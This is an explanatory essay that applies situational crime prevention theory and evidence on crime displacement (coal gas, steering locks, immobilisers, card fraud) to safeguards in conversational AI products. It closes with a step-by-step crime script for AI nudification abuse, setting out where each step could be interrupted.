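# Situational Crime Prevention and the Design of Conversational AI Products

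## What is situational crime prevention?

Situational crime prevention tries to reduce crime by changing the immediate settings in which people commit it. Its practitioners take one narrow kind of offence, work out how offenders carry it out, and then alter the place, object or procedure so that the offence takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. They do not try to change the offender's character or background. Examples include steering locks on cars and exact-change fare boxes on buses, which remove the need for drivers to carry change that robbers could steal.

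Criminologists developed situational crime prevention to deal with burglary, car theft and vandalism. It has an obvious attraction for the makers of chatbots and other AI assistants, because they control much of the setting in which misuse happens and can foresee some of the ways people will misuse their products, such as writing fraudulent messages or turning a photograph of a classmate into a naked image. Whether the approach can guide their design decisions depends a good deal on its assumptions about offenders, which go back to British government research in the 1970s.

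### Origins in the Home Office

The criminological research unit of the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, spent years studying whether institutions could reform young offenders, and found that they mostly could not. But the researchers noticed that whether a boy ran away from a training school, or offended again while living in a probation hostel, depended more on how the staff ran the place than on his personality or his past. *Crime As Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976) reports that nearly three times as many boys absconded from one school in November as in June, because the long dark nights made it easier.

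That short Home Office report founded the approach. In it, Mayhew and colleagues looked at ordinary crime in the same way. They studied damage to buses in Manchester and found most of it where the crew could not easily see. According to the textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms*, the upper deck of buses without a conductor had more than twenty times as many incidents as the lower. They also drew on a study of suicide in Birmingham, where deaths from domestic gas fell from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970 as the supply became less toxic. The city's overall suicide rate fell by 45 per cent over roughly the same years. If even suicide depended partly on having an easy means to hand, theft and vandalism might well too.

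Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief. Really? And So What?*, recalls that the report's first reviewer compared the work to playing with one's toes and predicted that it would not catch on. He also admits that the report did not call opportunity a cause of crime, partly because of timidity, and that he and the American criminologist Marcus Felson made the claim outright only in 1998. The claim matters in practice because removing opportunities should reduce crime if opportunity is a cause, but should just send a determined offender elsewhere if opportunity affects only when and where he strikes.

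*Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) begins by addressing the conventional view that physical measures only suppress an impulse to offend, which the person then acts on another time, perhaps in a worse way. Clarke worked instead from a simple model of choice, in which an offence depends on the person's motives and mood at the time, his moral view of the act, the opportunities he notices, and his estimate of the risks. Much of that can change within minutes, and some of it depends on the surroundings.

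Clarke's *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997) formally defines situational measures by three requirements. A measure must address a highly specific form of crime. It must manage, design or manipulate the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. It must also make the crime seem harder and riskier, or less rewarding and less excusable, to a wide range of offenders.

Situational crime prevention targets specific offences, and even "burglary" is too broad a category. In one British city that Clarke describes, burglars looking for cash and jewellery went on foot to older houses near the centre, while those looking for televisions drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere inconspicuous to park. Securing the point of entry made sense in the centre, but in the suburbs it made more sense to open the parking places to view. By this standard, "misuse of AI" is too broad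 to design against. Writing a romance scam and making a naked image of a classmate are different offences with different steps, and there is no reason to expect one safeguard to suit both.

### What the approach assumes about offenders

Clarke and his collaborator Derek Cornish assume that offenders make choices, though often hasty and ill-informed ones. Offenders want ordinary things such as money, sex, status or excitement, and they take some account of effort, risk and likely reward before they act. Few measures make a crime impossible, but they don't have to. People differ in how much they want the proceeds, so making an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding will put off those for whom it was only just worth it, and the rest will carry on. The value of a safeguard that a determined user can get round therefore depends on how many users are that determined.

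Cornish and Clarke also separate the decision to take up a kind of crime, which may form over months, from the decisions someone makes while committing a particular offence. Situational measures act on the decisions made during the offence. Criminologists use crime scripts to set these decisions out step by step.

Routine activity theory, which arose in the United States independently of the British work, also supports the approach. In *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*, Cohen and Felson (1979) sought to explain why American crime had climbed so steeply in prosperous years, with robbery rates up 263 per cent and burglary rates up 200 per cent. They argued that a predatory crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target in the absence of a capable guardian. Changes in everyday life had affected the supply of targets and guardians, so crime could rise without any increase in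 the number of people inclined to steal. Televisions had become light enough to carry off, and more homes stood empty during the day because more women went out to work and more people lived alone.

A guardian is any person or system whose presence makes an offence less likely, such as a police officer, neighbour or doorman. Offenders' belief in a guardian often matters more than its actual capability. A dummy camera, for example, can deter vandals as long as they think it is real. Later writers added the "place manager", someone who looks after a location, such as a caretaker. In *Situational crime prevention*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the online place managers are internet service providers and the administrators and moderators of platforms. A system that monitors conversations with a chatbot would also be a guardian.

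Cohen and Felson's theory fits chatbots imperfectly, though, because it describes crimes in which offender and target come together in one place. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a fraudulent email is alone with the product, and the email may not reach the victim until days later, through another service. Whoever runs the product therefore has to do any guarding during the conversation, which gives one party more responsibility than the original theory did.

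### Five families and twenty-five techniques

Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, sort situational measures into five families, with five techniques in each.

| Family | Everyday example | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | A steering lock on a car | Harden targets; control access; screen exits; deflect offenders; control tools and weapons |
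| Increase the risk | Better street lighting | Extend guardianship; assist natural surveillance; reduce anonymity; use place managers; strengthen formal surveillance |
| Reduce the rewards | A shop tag that stains a garment if a thief pulls it off | Conceal targets; remove targets; identify property; disrupt markets; deny benefits |
| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures for rival football fans | Reduce frustration and stress; avoid disputes; reduce emotional arousal; neutralise peer pressure; discourage imitation |
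| Remove excuses | A roadside display that shows drivers their speed | Set rules; post instructions; alert conscience; assist compliance; control drugs and alcohol |

Clarke's scheme expanded through debate. His 1992 version had twelve techniques, grouped by whether they increased the effort of crime, increased its risks or reduced its rewards. By 1997 he had added a fourth group, removing excuses, which brought the total to sixteen. For example, a driver who sees his speed on a roadside display can no longer tell himself that he hadn't noticed it.

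The family of provocations was added in response to Richard Wortley, a critic who had worked on the control of prisons. He objected that the scheme assumed offenders were already motivated, when settings can also supply the motive. Settings can prompt people (an open window suggests a burglary), put pressure on them (their friends are stealing), give them a kind of permission ("everyone's on the take") or provoke them with noise, crowding and frustration. In Wortley's account, the setting first arouses the wish to offend and then offers an opportunity to act on it, and prevention can intervene at either point. He proposed sixteen techniques for controlling these influences, to complement Clarke's sixteen for controlling opportunity.

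Cornish and Clarke accepted Wortley's techniques more readily than his theory. They replied that provocations rarely create a motive from nothing, because people bring their desires and grievances with them. A remark that starts a fight with one man may have no effect on another. They expected provocation to matter most in harsh places that people cannot leave, especially prisons. So they merged Wortley's list into the existing one instead of giving it equal standing, which produced a list of twenty-five techniques. The exact number is not very important, since they call the list "just a paper exercise and a provisional one" and UNODC notes that one technique can serve several of the strategies at once.

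Their reply also contains a rough sketch of three kinds of offender, which is arguably more useful than the table. The predatory offender arrives ready to act, has few scruples and considers only effort, risk and reward. The mundane offender has scruples and needs an excuse. The provoked offender had no plan to offend until something in the setting prompted it. Cornish and Clarke themselves call these caricatures, but the three types lead to different predictions. A notice that an act is illegal will do little to deter a predatory offender but may be enough to deter a mundane one. Wortley's point applies fairly directly to software, since an image app with a button labelled "undress" gives users the idea as well as the means.

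### Where deterrence comes in

Deterrence means using the threat of punishment to prevent an offence. A car lock involves no such threat, but it can stop a thief who is certain he won't be caught, or persuade him that the car is not worth the trouble. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, call this loss of interest "discouragement". The effort now outweighs the reward, although the risk of arrest has not changed. Their example is the screens that London post offices installed to frustrate robberies rather than to help make arrests.

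Cameras and warnings work differently, at least partly through deterrence. They make people think they are more likely to be caught, which people fear mainly because of what follows. Clarke and Weisburd describe a fleet of 80 double-decker buses in the north of England, of which two had live cameras and three had dummies. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. It helped that the cameras led to some well-publicised apprehensions of young vandals, and that one of the "video buses" toured local schools. The children knew that cameras could identify them but not which buses had one.

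Situational prevention and deterrence overlap in measures that raise the perceived risk of detection. A plain lock is situational prevention but not deterrence, because it threatens nobody. A longer prison sentence is purely a deterrent, since it increases the threat without changing the setting.

This matters online, where the best-tested measures are warnings. NSCR's *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), a factsheet from a Dutch crime research institute, covers only studies that measured cybercrime before and after a measure and used a comparable control group, and only experiments with warning banners qualified. Some banners told people that someone was watching them, which is a threat. Others told them that the act was illegal, which could remind them of punishment or remove the excuse of not knowing. A successful experiment with a warning is therefore weaker support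 for situational prevention as a whole than it first appears, because it does not show that a measure which only adds effort would work as well. If the effect comes from fear of detection, it could also fade once users learn that nobody is watching.

### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

Displacement occurs when offenders who are blocked from committing a crime shift to another place, time, target, method or tool. Criminologists also count cases where offenders switch to a different crime, or where a new offender replaces one who gave up. When new British cars began to come with steering locks in 1971, thieves in London took fewer new cars and more old ones, which had no locks.

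Mayhew and colleagues already recognized that some forms of displacement are more likely than others. A burglar who encounters alarms in a wealthy suburb may learn to disable them or choose a house without one, but is unlikely to start robbing banks, which takes a team and carries far greater risks. Reviews have generally found less displacement than critics feared. With chatbots, the most likely form is switching tools. A user blocked by one product can try another or download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run and alter it.

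Diffusion of benefits, the reverse of displacement, is a fall in crime beyond the places or targets that a measure covers. The bus fleet is an example, since 75 of the 80 buses had no camera of any kind. Clarke found another in parts of New Jersey, where annoying calls fell by about 20 per cent after the introduction of Caller-ID, which shows the number of an incoming call. Only 1 or 2 per cent of customers had the device, but callers could not tell which ones. Diffusion can also occur without fear of arrest. After the London post offices installed their screens, robbers also attacked fewer of the staff and customers whom the screens did not protect, apparently because they had concluded that security was tighter in general.

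In all these cases, offenders overestimated how far the measure reached. Such a mistake is presumably less likely to last among people who can test a chatbot for free and compare notes online about what it lets through.

### The product as the setting

An AI model is the trained system that takes in text or images and produces a reply. An AI product is what people use, and it includes the model along with accounts, an interface, filters, features such as image upload, monitoring, and rules of use. ChatGPT is a product that runs on the GPT models, and other companies build quite different products on the same models.

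Situational crime prevention treats the product as the setting in which crime can occur. Clarke wrote of organisations whose "products, services and operations spawn opportunities" for crime. He had phone companies and car parks in mind, but the description fits a chatbot company reasonably well. The company decides whether a user needs an account, whether an image tool accepts photographs of real people, and whether anyone reviews suspicious conversations. It can change all of that without retraining the model. The model is also part of the setting, but whether it refuses a request usually depends on how the developer trained it.

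The analogy with a car park is imperfect because a car park gives a thief access to cars but does not help him break into them, whereas a chatbot may write the fraudulent message itself. It is the offender's tool as well as his surroundings. Clarke called the tools that particular crimes require, such as guns, cars and credit cards, "crime facilitators", and the twenty-five techniques include controls on tools. A shop can refuse to sell spray paint to a teenager but has no control over what a customer later does with the can. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers keeps some control over its use, because every request passes through them. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on publication, since anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without an account or monitoring and can try to train the refusals away.

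## Does making crime harder reduce it or only move it?

Critics of situational prevention expect almost every scheme to displace crime, so that a lock on one house sends the burglar to a neighbour's. Criminologists have checked this against changes to gas supplies, cars, telephones and bank cards. Hardly any of these changes were experiments. Governments or industries made them, often for unrelated reasons, and researchers studied the records afterwards, so the choice of comparison matters a good deal.

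### Domestic gas and suicide

The most famous evidence concerns suicide rather than crime. In the 1950s the gas piped into British homes was poisonous, and in 1958 it accounted for 2,637 of the 5,298 suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually made it less toxic and then replaced it with natural gas. In 1977 there were 3,944 suicides, only eight of them by gas. Clarke and Mayhew (1988) traced total suicides and gas suicides year by year, and Lester sets out their figures in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*. Gas suicides fell by 2,629 over the period, while suicides by all other methods rose by 1,275. Even if all the additional people who used other methods would otherwise have used gas, slightly more than half of the fall in gas suicides represents lives saved.

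The coal gas evidence compares one population before and after the change, with no control group. Its main strength is the timing, since *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in both sexes and at every age as the carbon monoxide in the supply fell. There was still some switching to other methods. *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel) found that deaths from drug overdose rose among women and younger men and partly offset the gain, though no other method showed an immediate increase.

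Evidence from other countries is harder to interpret. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell from 14.0 per million people in 1962 to 0.4 in 1973, yet the total rate rose from about 66 to 86. Suicides by other methods therefore rose by about 34 per million, roughly two and a half times the fall in gas suicides, so displacement can't explain the whole increase and something else must have raised the Dutch rate. Clarke and Mayhew argued in a later paper that this upward trend had hidden the benefit. Lester reanalysed the Dutch figures and still found evidence of some displacement.

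A falling background trend can inflate the apparent benefit in England, just as a rising one can hide a benefit in the Netherlands. But gas accounted for half of all suicides in England and Wales before the change and only about a fifth in the Netherlands, so the same kind of effect would be much easier to see in the English figures. For all the poisons taken together, Lim and colleagues found no shift to other methods comparable in size to the reductions.

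Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, surveyed 20 systematic reviews covering gas, pesticides, medicines, firearms and barriers at heights. They judged several restrictions effective, but rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality.

Clarke and Mayhew, like the 1976 Home Office report, extended the lesson to crime, arguing that most crime is less deeply motivated than suicide. The argument is clever but has a gap. Many suicide attempts are impulsive, and the crisis may pass before the person finds another means, whereas someone who steals for a living will still need money next week. The gas figures are good evidence that people do not automatically switch when one method is blocked, but they are a poor guide to how often thieves do.

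### Steering locks and immobilisers

After steering locks arrived in 1971, London car thieves switched to older models, one of the clearest cases of displacement on record. *Situational measures and mechanisms* reports that thefts of new cars in the London data fell from 192 in 1969 to 47 in 1973, while thefts of older cars rose from 725 to 871. The locks protected the cars that had them, but total thefts barely changed, going from 917 to 918.

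*Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) describes West Germany's 1961 regulations, which, by contrast, required locks on cars already on the road as well as new ones, and on all but the slowest motorcycles. Owners had until the middle of 1962 to comply, after which thieves could not simply switch to older cars without locks. Vehicle thefts in 1963 were 20 per cent below those of 1960, and the rate per registered vehicle kept falling for several years. Mayhew and colleagues had reported a 63 per cent fall in car thefts, an error Webb traces to police statistics that included motorcycles before 1963 and left them out afterwards.

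British thieves could still steal older cars without the locks until those cars were scrapped. During the 1980s, thefts *from* vehicles doubled in England and Wales, while thefts *of* vehicles rose by only about a fifth. Webb also noticed that owners were recovering fewer of their stolen cars. Since joyriders usually abandon the cars they take and professionals do not, this suggests that the locks deterred casual thieves but not professionals, although some of the missing cars were probably falsely reported stolen to claim insurance.

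The electronic immobiliser, which stops an engine from starting without the car's own key, allowed a better test. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, though manufacturers had begun fitting them a few years earlier, in different models at different times. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used Dutch records for 24 models from 1995 to 2008 to compare theft rates for cars built before and after the device became standard, allowing for the model, the age of the car and the year of the theft. Because the rule depended on when a car was built, not on its risk of theft, the comparison comes fairly close to an experiment.

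Cars with immobilisers had a 72 per cent lower theft rate, but older cars without them suffered about 26 per cent more theft than before. Van Ours and Vollaard subtract the second figure from the first to get a net reduction of 46 per cent. This estimate is rough because the two percentages apply to different groups of cars whose sizes changed every year, and the figure for older cars is imprecise. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), the version published in the *Economic Journal*, puts the net reduction at 40 per cent. By either estimate, thieves switched targets, but most of the benefit remained.

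In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a Home Office study, Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) compare police figures from seven countries. Vehicle thefts fell by between 34 and 46 per cent in the five years after half of a country's vehicles had immobilisers, even where they had been rising. Results before that point were much less encouraging. Australian thefts, for example, rose until 2001 because there were still plenty of unprotected cars to steal. In England and Wales, thefts had started falling before immobilisers were common, and had also fallen among unprotected cars, so Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit the devices with between a quarter and a half of the decline.

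The Home Office study also found that the share of vehicle crimes solved by the police hardly changed while thefts rose and fell, so the devices worked by making theft harder and not by getting more thieves caught. The experiments with online warnings leave open whether making an offence harder is enough to reduce it, but for car theft it evidently is. Thefts fell sharply, but some of the remaining thieves began breaking into houses for the keys or robbing drivers of them. A simple count of stolen cars would not show that these thefts were more serious.

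### Telephones and bank cards

Communications products resemble chatbots more closely, because the company that runs the service can change it for everyone, but the evidence is thinner. Annoying calls fell by about a fifth in Clarke's study of Caller-ID in New Jersey, but the study relied on a change the telephone company had already made. Lester points out that a proper experiment would have assigned the service at random to some states and not others, then compared obscene calls in the two groups. Without random assignment, something else about the areas with Caller-ID could account for part of the fall.

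It is also unclear what the callers did instead. Lester suggests that an obscene caller who fears identification might turn to indecent exposure. A count of annoying calls would still include someone who moved to a payphone, but not someone who switched to a different offence. Lester calls this kind of displacement "both hard to demonstrate and hard to rule out", which seems right.

Mobile-phone cloning was a more professional crime. Early American mobile phones broadcast their identifying numbers, which a thief could pick up with a scanner and program into another handset so that the real owner received the bill. During the 1990s the phone companies introduced PINs, software that detected unusual calling patterns, equipment that identified each handset's radio signature, and finally phones that could be authenticated without broadcasting their secret keys. Cloning had almost disappeared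 by the end of the decade.

The evidence is a comparison of the industry's cloning losses before and after phone companies introduced defences, with losses from other phone frauds used to check whether offenders switched to those. The obvious substitute was opening an account in a false name. That fraud continued, but it does not seem to have grown enough to replace what cloners had lost. Each false account requires a new deception, whereas a cloner could collect many numbers at once from a roadside. Because the companies added several defences over the same few years, the loss figures cannot show how much each one contributed.

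Bank card fraud did move from shops to telephone and internet purchases after British banks and shops replaced the signature with a chip in the card and a PIN in the mid-2000s. A thief with a stolen card could no longer buy goods by signing alone, and a copy of the magnetic stripe was of little use in a shop that required the chip. But buying by telephone or over the internet still required only the details printed on the card. Fraud on these remote purchases rose steeply, and by 2008 Britain's total card losses were higher than before the change.

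Some of that rise would have happened without displacement, because online shopping was growing quickly. Still, the conditions for switching were very favorable. Fraudsters could keep using the same kind of stolen information, for the same kind of reward, through a channel that was growing every year and that the new measure did not affect.

### Measuring how much moves

To compare cases like these, researchers need a way to express displacement as a share of the gain. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed one in 2003, the weighted displacement quotient. It takes counts of crime in three areas, before the measure (0) and after it (1):

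$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{B_1/C_1 - B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1 - A_0/C_0}$$

*A* is the protected area, *B* is a nearby area to which crime might move, and *C* is a comparison area that the measure should not affect. Dividing by *C* adjusts for any general rise or fall in crime. The numerator is the change in *B* and the denominator is the change in *A*, so the quotient only makes sense if crime in *A* has fallen relative to *C*.

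Suppose burglaries in the protected area fall from 200 to 120, those nearby rise from 100 to 110, and the comparison area stays at 1,000. Divided by the comparison area's count, the nearby figure changes by 0.110 − 0.100 = 0.010 and the protected figure by 0.120 − 0.200 = −0.080. Dividing the first change by the second gives −0.125, which means that displacement has cancelled one eighth of the reduction. A positive result would mean that burglary had fallen nearby as well, which is called diffusion of benefits. A result of −1 would mean that displacement had cancelled the whole reduction, and a result below −1 would mean that the measure had made matters worse overall.

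The London car figures give a quotient of almost exactly −1 if new cars are *A*, older cars are *B*, and car theft in general was steady. The burglary example shows why the assumption of a steady background matters. If burglaries in the comparison area had fallen from 1,000 to 900 and the other numbers had stayed the same, part of the improvement in the protected area would have happened anyway, and the nearby area would have done worse than the general trend predicted. The quotient would then be −0.33, meaning that a third of the gain was lost instead of an eighth.

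The evaluator must choose *B* just as carefully. If it is too small, crime may move beyond it undetected, but if it is very large, ordinary fluctuation will hide a modest shift. The quotient also measures movement only into *B*, so an evaluation of chip and PIN that used a neighbouring country's shops as *B* would have missed any fraud that moved to remote purchases.

### What the reviews found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is the review that defenders of situational prevention cite most often. Guerette and Bowers began with more than 200 evaluations and found 102 in which researchers had looked for displacement or diffusion, or had reported enough for others to check. Many had looked in several ways, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of them and diffusion of benefits in 27 per cent.

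A guide for police from the U.S.-based Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks down almost all the observations by type.

| Where crime might have moved | Times evaluators looked | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

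The overall finding that displacement and diffusion are about equally common depends heavily on the first row. Evaluators found diffusion more often than displacement in neighbouring places, but less often in every other row. Without the first row, displacement appears in 84 of 300 observations (28 per cent) and diffusion in 52 (17 per cent), so displacement is still far from inevitable. A chatbot has no neighbouring places, so its makers should probably give more weight to the rows on targets and methods, where the evidence is scarcer and less encouraging.

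These figures also count how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved. Guerette and Bowers had suitable data for measuring the amount from only 13 studies, all on movement between places. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area.

Later reviews agree. In 2012, Johnson and colleagues updated the work on situational measures, calculated the size of the effects, and again found diffusion to nearby places at least as likely as displacement. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reported slightly more favourable results for police operations aimed at small areas, finding diffusion more likely than displacement. But the reviews share several authors and some of the same studies, so they do not independently confirm one another.

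An older review of similar evidence, by Hesseling in 1994, gives a different impression. It found no displacement in 40 per cent of 55 studies and at least some in the rest. The two reviews don't contradict each other, because they count differently. If a study examines four kinds of displacement and finds one, Hesseling counts it as a "yes", while Guerette and Bowers count it as one "yes" in four. Displacement is therefore common but rarely complete.

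### How far to trust the evidence

Few of these studies are randomised trials. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites one, a police project in Lowell, Massachusetts, which caused no significant displacement to the surrounding areas. Even such trials have a weakness, because researchers can randomly choose which places get the measure but not which areas surround them, and those areas may differ from the ones used for comparison.

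Most of the other evaluations compare crime before and after a scheme, so they cannot prove that the scheme caused a rise in neighboring areas. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. This modest standard can mislead in either direction, because burglary in a neighboring area may rise for unrelated reasons or fall because it was falling everywhere.

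Publication bias probably makes displacement look rarer than it is. Agencies have more reason to write up a scheme that worked than one that failed or merely pushed crime into the next district. If schemes that displaced crime tend to go unpublished, the true rate of displacement is higher than 26 per cent, though nobody knows by how much.

The most serious weakness is that evaluators did not look for every kind of displacement. Nearly half of the observations concern movement to another place, usually the streets immediately around the scheme. Only 9 per cent concern a change of method and 5 per cent a change of time. Evaluators may have checked for those mainly when they had reason to expect them, so the high rate for "another time" may be overstated. Offenders can also disappear from the data altogether. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing mentions moves to another police area, to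 shoplifting, which shops seldom report, and to internet fraud, which is hard to detect.

Follow-up periods are also often short, and offenders can take time to adapt. When one British scheme blocked access to the backs of houses, burglars eventually began to use the front instead. An evaluation that stopped early would have missed this change. The scheme still succeeded, since burglary in the area fell substantially.

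The reviews are good evidence against the claim that crime always moves, but much weaker evidence that it will not move in a particular case, and weakest where any move would probably be to a new method.

### When displacement stayed small

Whether blocked crime moves elsewhere depends heavily on how committed the offender is. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the early 1980s, only 43 per cent said they would look for another opportunity after being prevented from committing an offence. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. The European Crime Prevention Network's briefing *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) therefore treats giving up as a normal response to a blocked opportunity. People who steal to pay for drugs, or who make their living from crime, are more likely to keep looking.

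The alternative also has to be worth the effort. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a casual shoplifter, who will not travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security. Offenders prefer places, targets and techniques they already know, and switching to others takes effort and adds risk. A thief facing a new car with a steering lock could turn to an older model down the road and use the same skills. The card fraudster could switch almost as easily, and so, it seems, can a blocked chatbot user with another tool open in the next tab. The phone cloner, however, had to learn a slower and more laborious fraud.

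In the car cases, the effect on total thefts depended a good deal on how many vehicles were protected. West Germany fitted locks to old and new vehicles within about a year, and thefts fell at once. Britain fitted them only to new cars, and in 1973 only 37 per cent of the cars in London had one. Immobilisers followed the same pattern, with thefts falling sharply and consistently after half the vehicles in a country had one. A strong safeguard on a small share of targets can protect their owners very well while barely reducing the total number of crimes.

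Finally, the barrier has to last. For about ten years, the immobiliser was almost impossible to defeat without the key. Then thieves found a way to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without one. In 2016, Morgan and colleagues could not tell whether thefts were still low because the reprogramming equipment was too much trouble for casual thieves or because most of them had not yet heard of it.

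## How does abuse of a conversational AI unfold, and where can it be interrupted?

An immobiliser acts at a single moment, when a thief tries to start the car. By then he has found tools, got into the car park, waited until nobody was looking and picked a car, and he still has to drive out and do something with it. Criminologists call the full sequence of steps a crime script. The offender has to succeed at each step, so someone could stop him at any of them.

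Cornish, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science, where researchers had argued that people have mental scripts for routine activities. In a restaurant, for example, they know to go in, wait for a table, read the menu, order, eat, pay and leave. Cornish thought offenders had similar routines, and that a crime that looks mindless may take little thought because the offender has practised it. He also suggested a general template, running from preparation and entry to the setting, through the main act, to the aftermath and exit. The template is mainly useful as a checklist, because trying to fill it in shows an analyst what is still unknown, such as how the offender prepared.

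The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understand the crime from beginning to end* sets out Cornish's script for joyriding, with a response for each stage. The fairly long list includes immobilisers, shops controlling the sale of duplicate keys, barriers and attendants in car parks, and police watching the waste ground where joyriders dump the cars.

Cornish also noticed that professionals know most about the stages of a crime that matter to their own work. Police knew a lot about how thieves disguised stolen cars, which helps with detection, but had collected much less information that would help prevent the thefts. An AI company probably has a similar gap in its knowledge, because it can see the conversation in detail but little of what led up to it and almost nothing of what the user does with the answer.

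### Why each offence needs its own script

Theft includes robbery, which includes robbing people rather than shops, which in turn includes mugging on the subway. Cornish advised analysts to start at the most specific level, with real instances of one crime, and to group cases only if the offenders had carried them out in the same way. A joyrider wants a fast car for the evening, whereas an exporter wants a valuable one permanently, so watching waste ground for joyriders will not stop the exporter.

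*Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse* (2020) reached the same conclusion about an offence much closer to AI misuse. It used New Zealand court records of 18 people who had misused intimate images of current or former partners, and the researchers needed three scripts to describe the cases. Some offenders threatened to release images that the victim had shared with them, some took images from the victim's phone, and some filmed the victim secretly. A better phone lock would obstruct the people who took images from the phone, but not those who already had them.

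Cornish thought analysts also had to identify offenders' motives correctly. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten Australians who had made and shared fake sexual images of other people, and fifteen victims. The offenders spoke of curiosity, revenge and the approval of their friends, while some victims described demands for money. Abuse with any of these motives could begin with the same request to the same tool, but the later steps differ. Someone joking for friends' approval has to show them the image, while an extortionist only has to make the victim believe him.

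### Nudifying an acquaintance's photograph

Nudification means using AI to turn a photograph of a real person into a nude or sexual image without that person's consent. When the offender knows the victim, the script has roughly seven steps.

| Step | Who or what could intervene | Possible measure | Family of techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a photo | Schools, social networks, the person pictured | Limit who can see and copy photos | Reduce the rewards, by concealing targets |
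| Find a tool | Search engines, app stores, advertising platforms | Remove listings and adverts | Increase the effort; reduce provocations |
| Open an account | The AI company, sign-in services, payment companies | Tie the account to a traceable person | Increase the risk |
| Make the request | The model, filters, a notice on the screen | Refuse, and explain that the act is abusive | Increase the effort; remove excuses |
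| Try again after a refusal | A monitoring system, human reviewers | Connect the attempts and restrict the account | Increase the risk and the effort |
| Save the image | A filter on finished images | Withhold the image | Reduce the rewards |
| Share it or threaten with it | Social networks, messaging services, schools, friends, police | Remove copies, act on reports, support the victim | Reduce the rewards; increase the risk |

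Obtaining the photo is the hardest step to interrupt. It is usually an innocent picture from a yearbook or a social media page, and the offender may have taken it himself. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that some schools in Australia and South Korea have let students remove their pictures from the yearbook, which makes the likely victims responsible for prevention.

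Abuse can be interrupted at more points when the offender goes looking for a tool. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child-safety organisation Thorn, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, of whom 24 said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. Most of the 24 had learned about the tools through social media (71 per cent) or a search engine (53 per cent), and 70 per cent had downloaded an app from an app store. With so few people the exact percentages mean little, but other evidence also points to these ordinary intermediaries. Ding and colleagues cite an investigation that found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in pictures. Both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage.

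Some of the advertising comes from users. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined six Reddit forums, where 1,543 of 17,386 users had mentioned a commercial nudification app. Two thirds of those had also posted a referral link. Mentions of one popular app dropped suddenly around October 2025, when its owner changed the terms of service so that it could cancel rewards and remove users' credits. The timing suggests that people had been promoting the app for the rewards, though there is no sign that the owner was trying to prevent abuse. Reducing the rewards would here target promoters, who may never make an image themselves.

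General-purpose chatbots shorten the crime script. Someone who uses a chatbot for homework has already found the tool and opened an account before he thinks of the offence, so he may meet no obstacle until he makes the request. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, found users sharing links to general-purpose AI services as well as dedicated nudification sites.

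The dedicated sites depend on other companies. Ding and colleagues describe an audit of 85 of them, in which 53 offered Google's simple sign-in and 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery. Withdrawing such services can have a large effect. The best-known site for sharing sexual deepfakes, which had more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a critical supplier stopped serving it.

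The request gives the company its first direct evidence of what the user wants. The model can refuse it, and so can a classifier, a separate model that scores a prompt, an image or an answer for signs of abuse. A notice can also explain that the act harms a real person and may be a crime. In Thorn's survey, 19 per cent of young people thought it was legal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of another minor, so the notice would tell some users something new, though most of the others already know it.

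A second attempt after a refusal is stronger evidence of intent to abuse the product than the first attempt. A single request might be a bad joke, but a series of rewordings looks deliberate, and a product that checks each message separately will miss the pattern. Trying again is not conclusive evidence, though, because people also do it when the filter blocks a harmless holiday photo by mistake.

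Saving is the last step the company controls, because it cannot take back a picture once the user has a copy. A classifier can check the finished picture before the user sees it, which may catch an abusive request whose wording seemed harmless.

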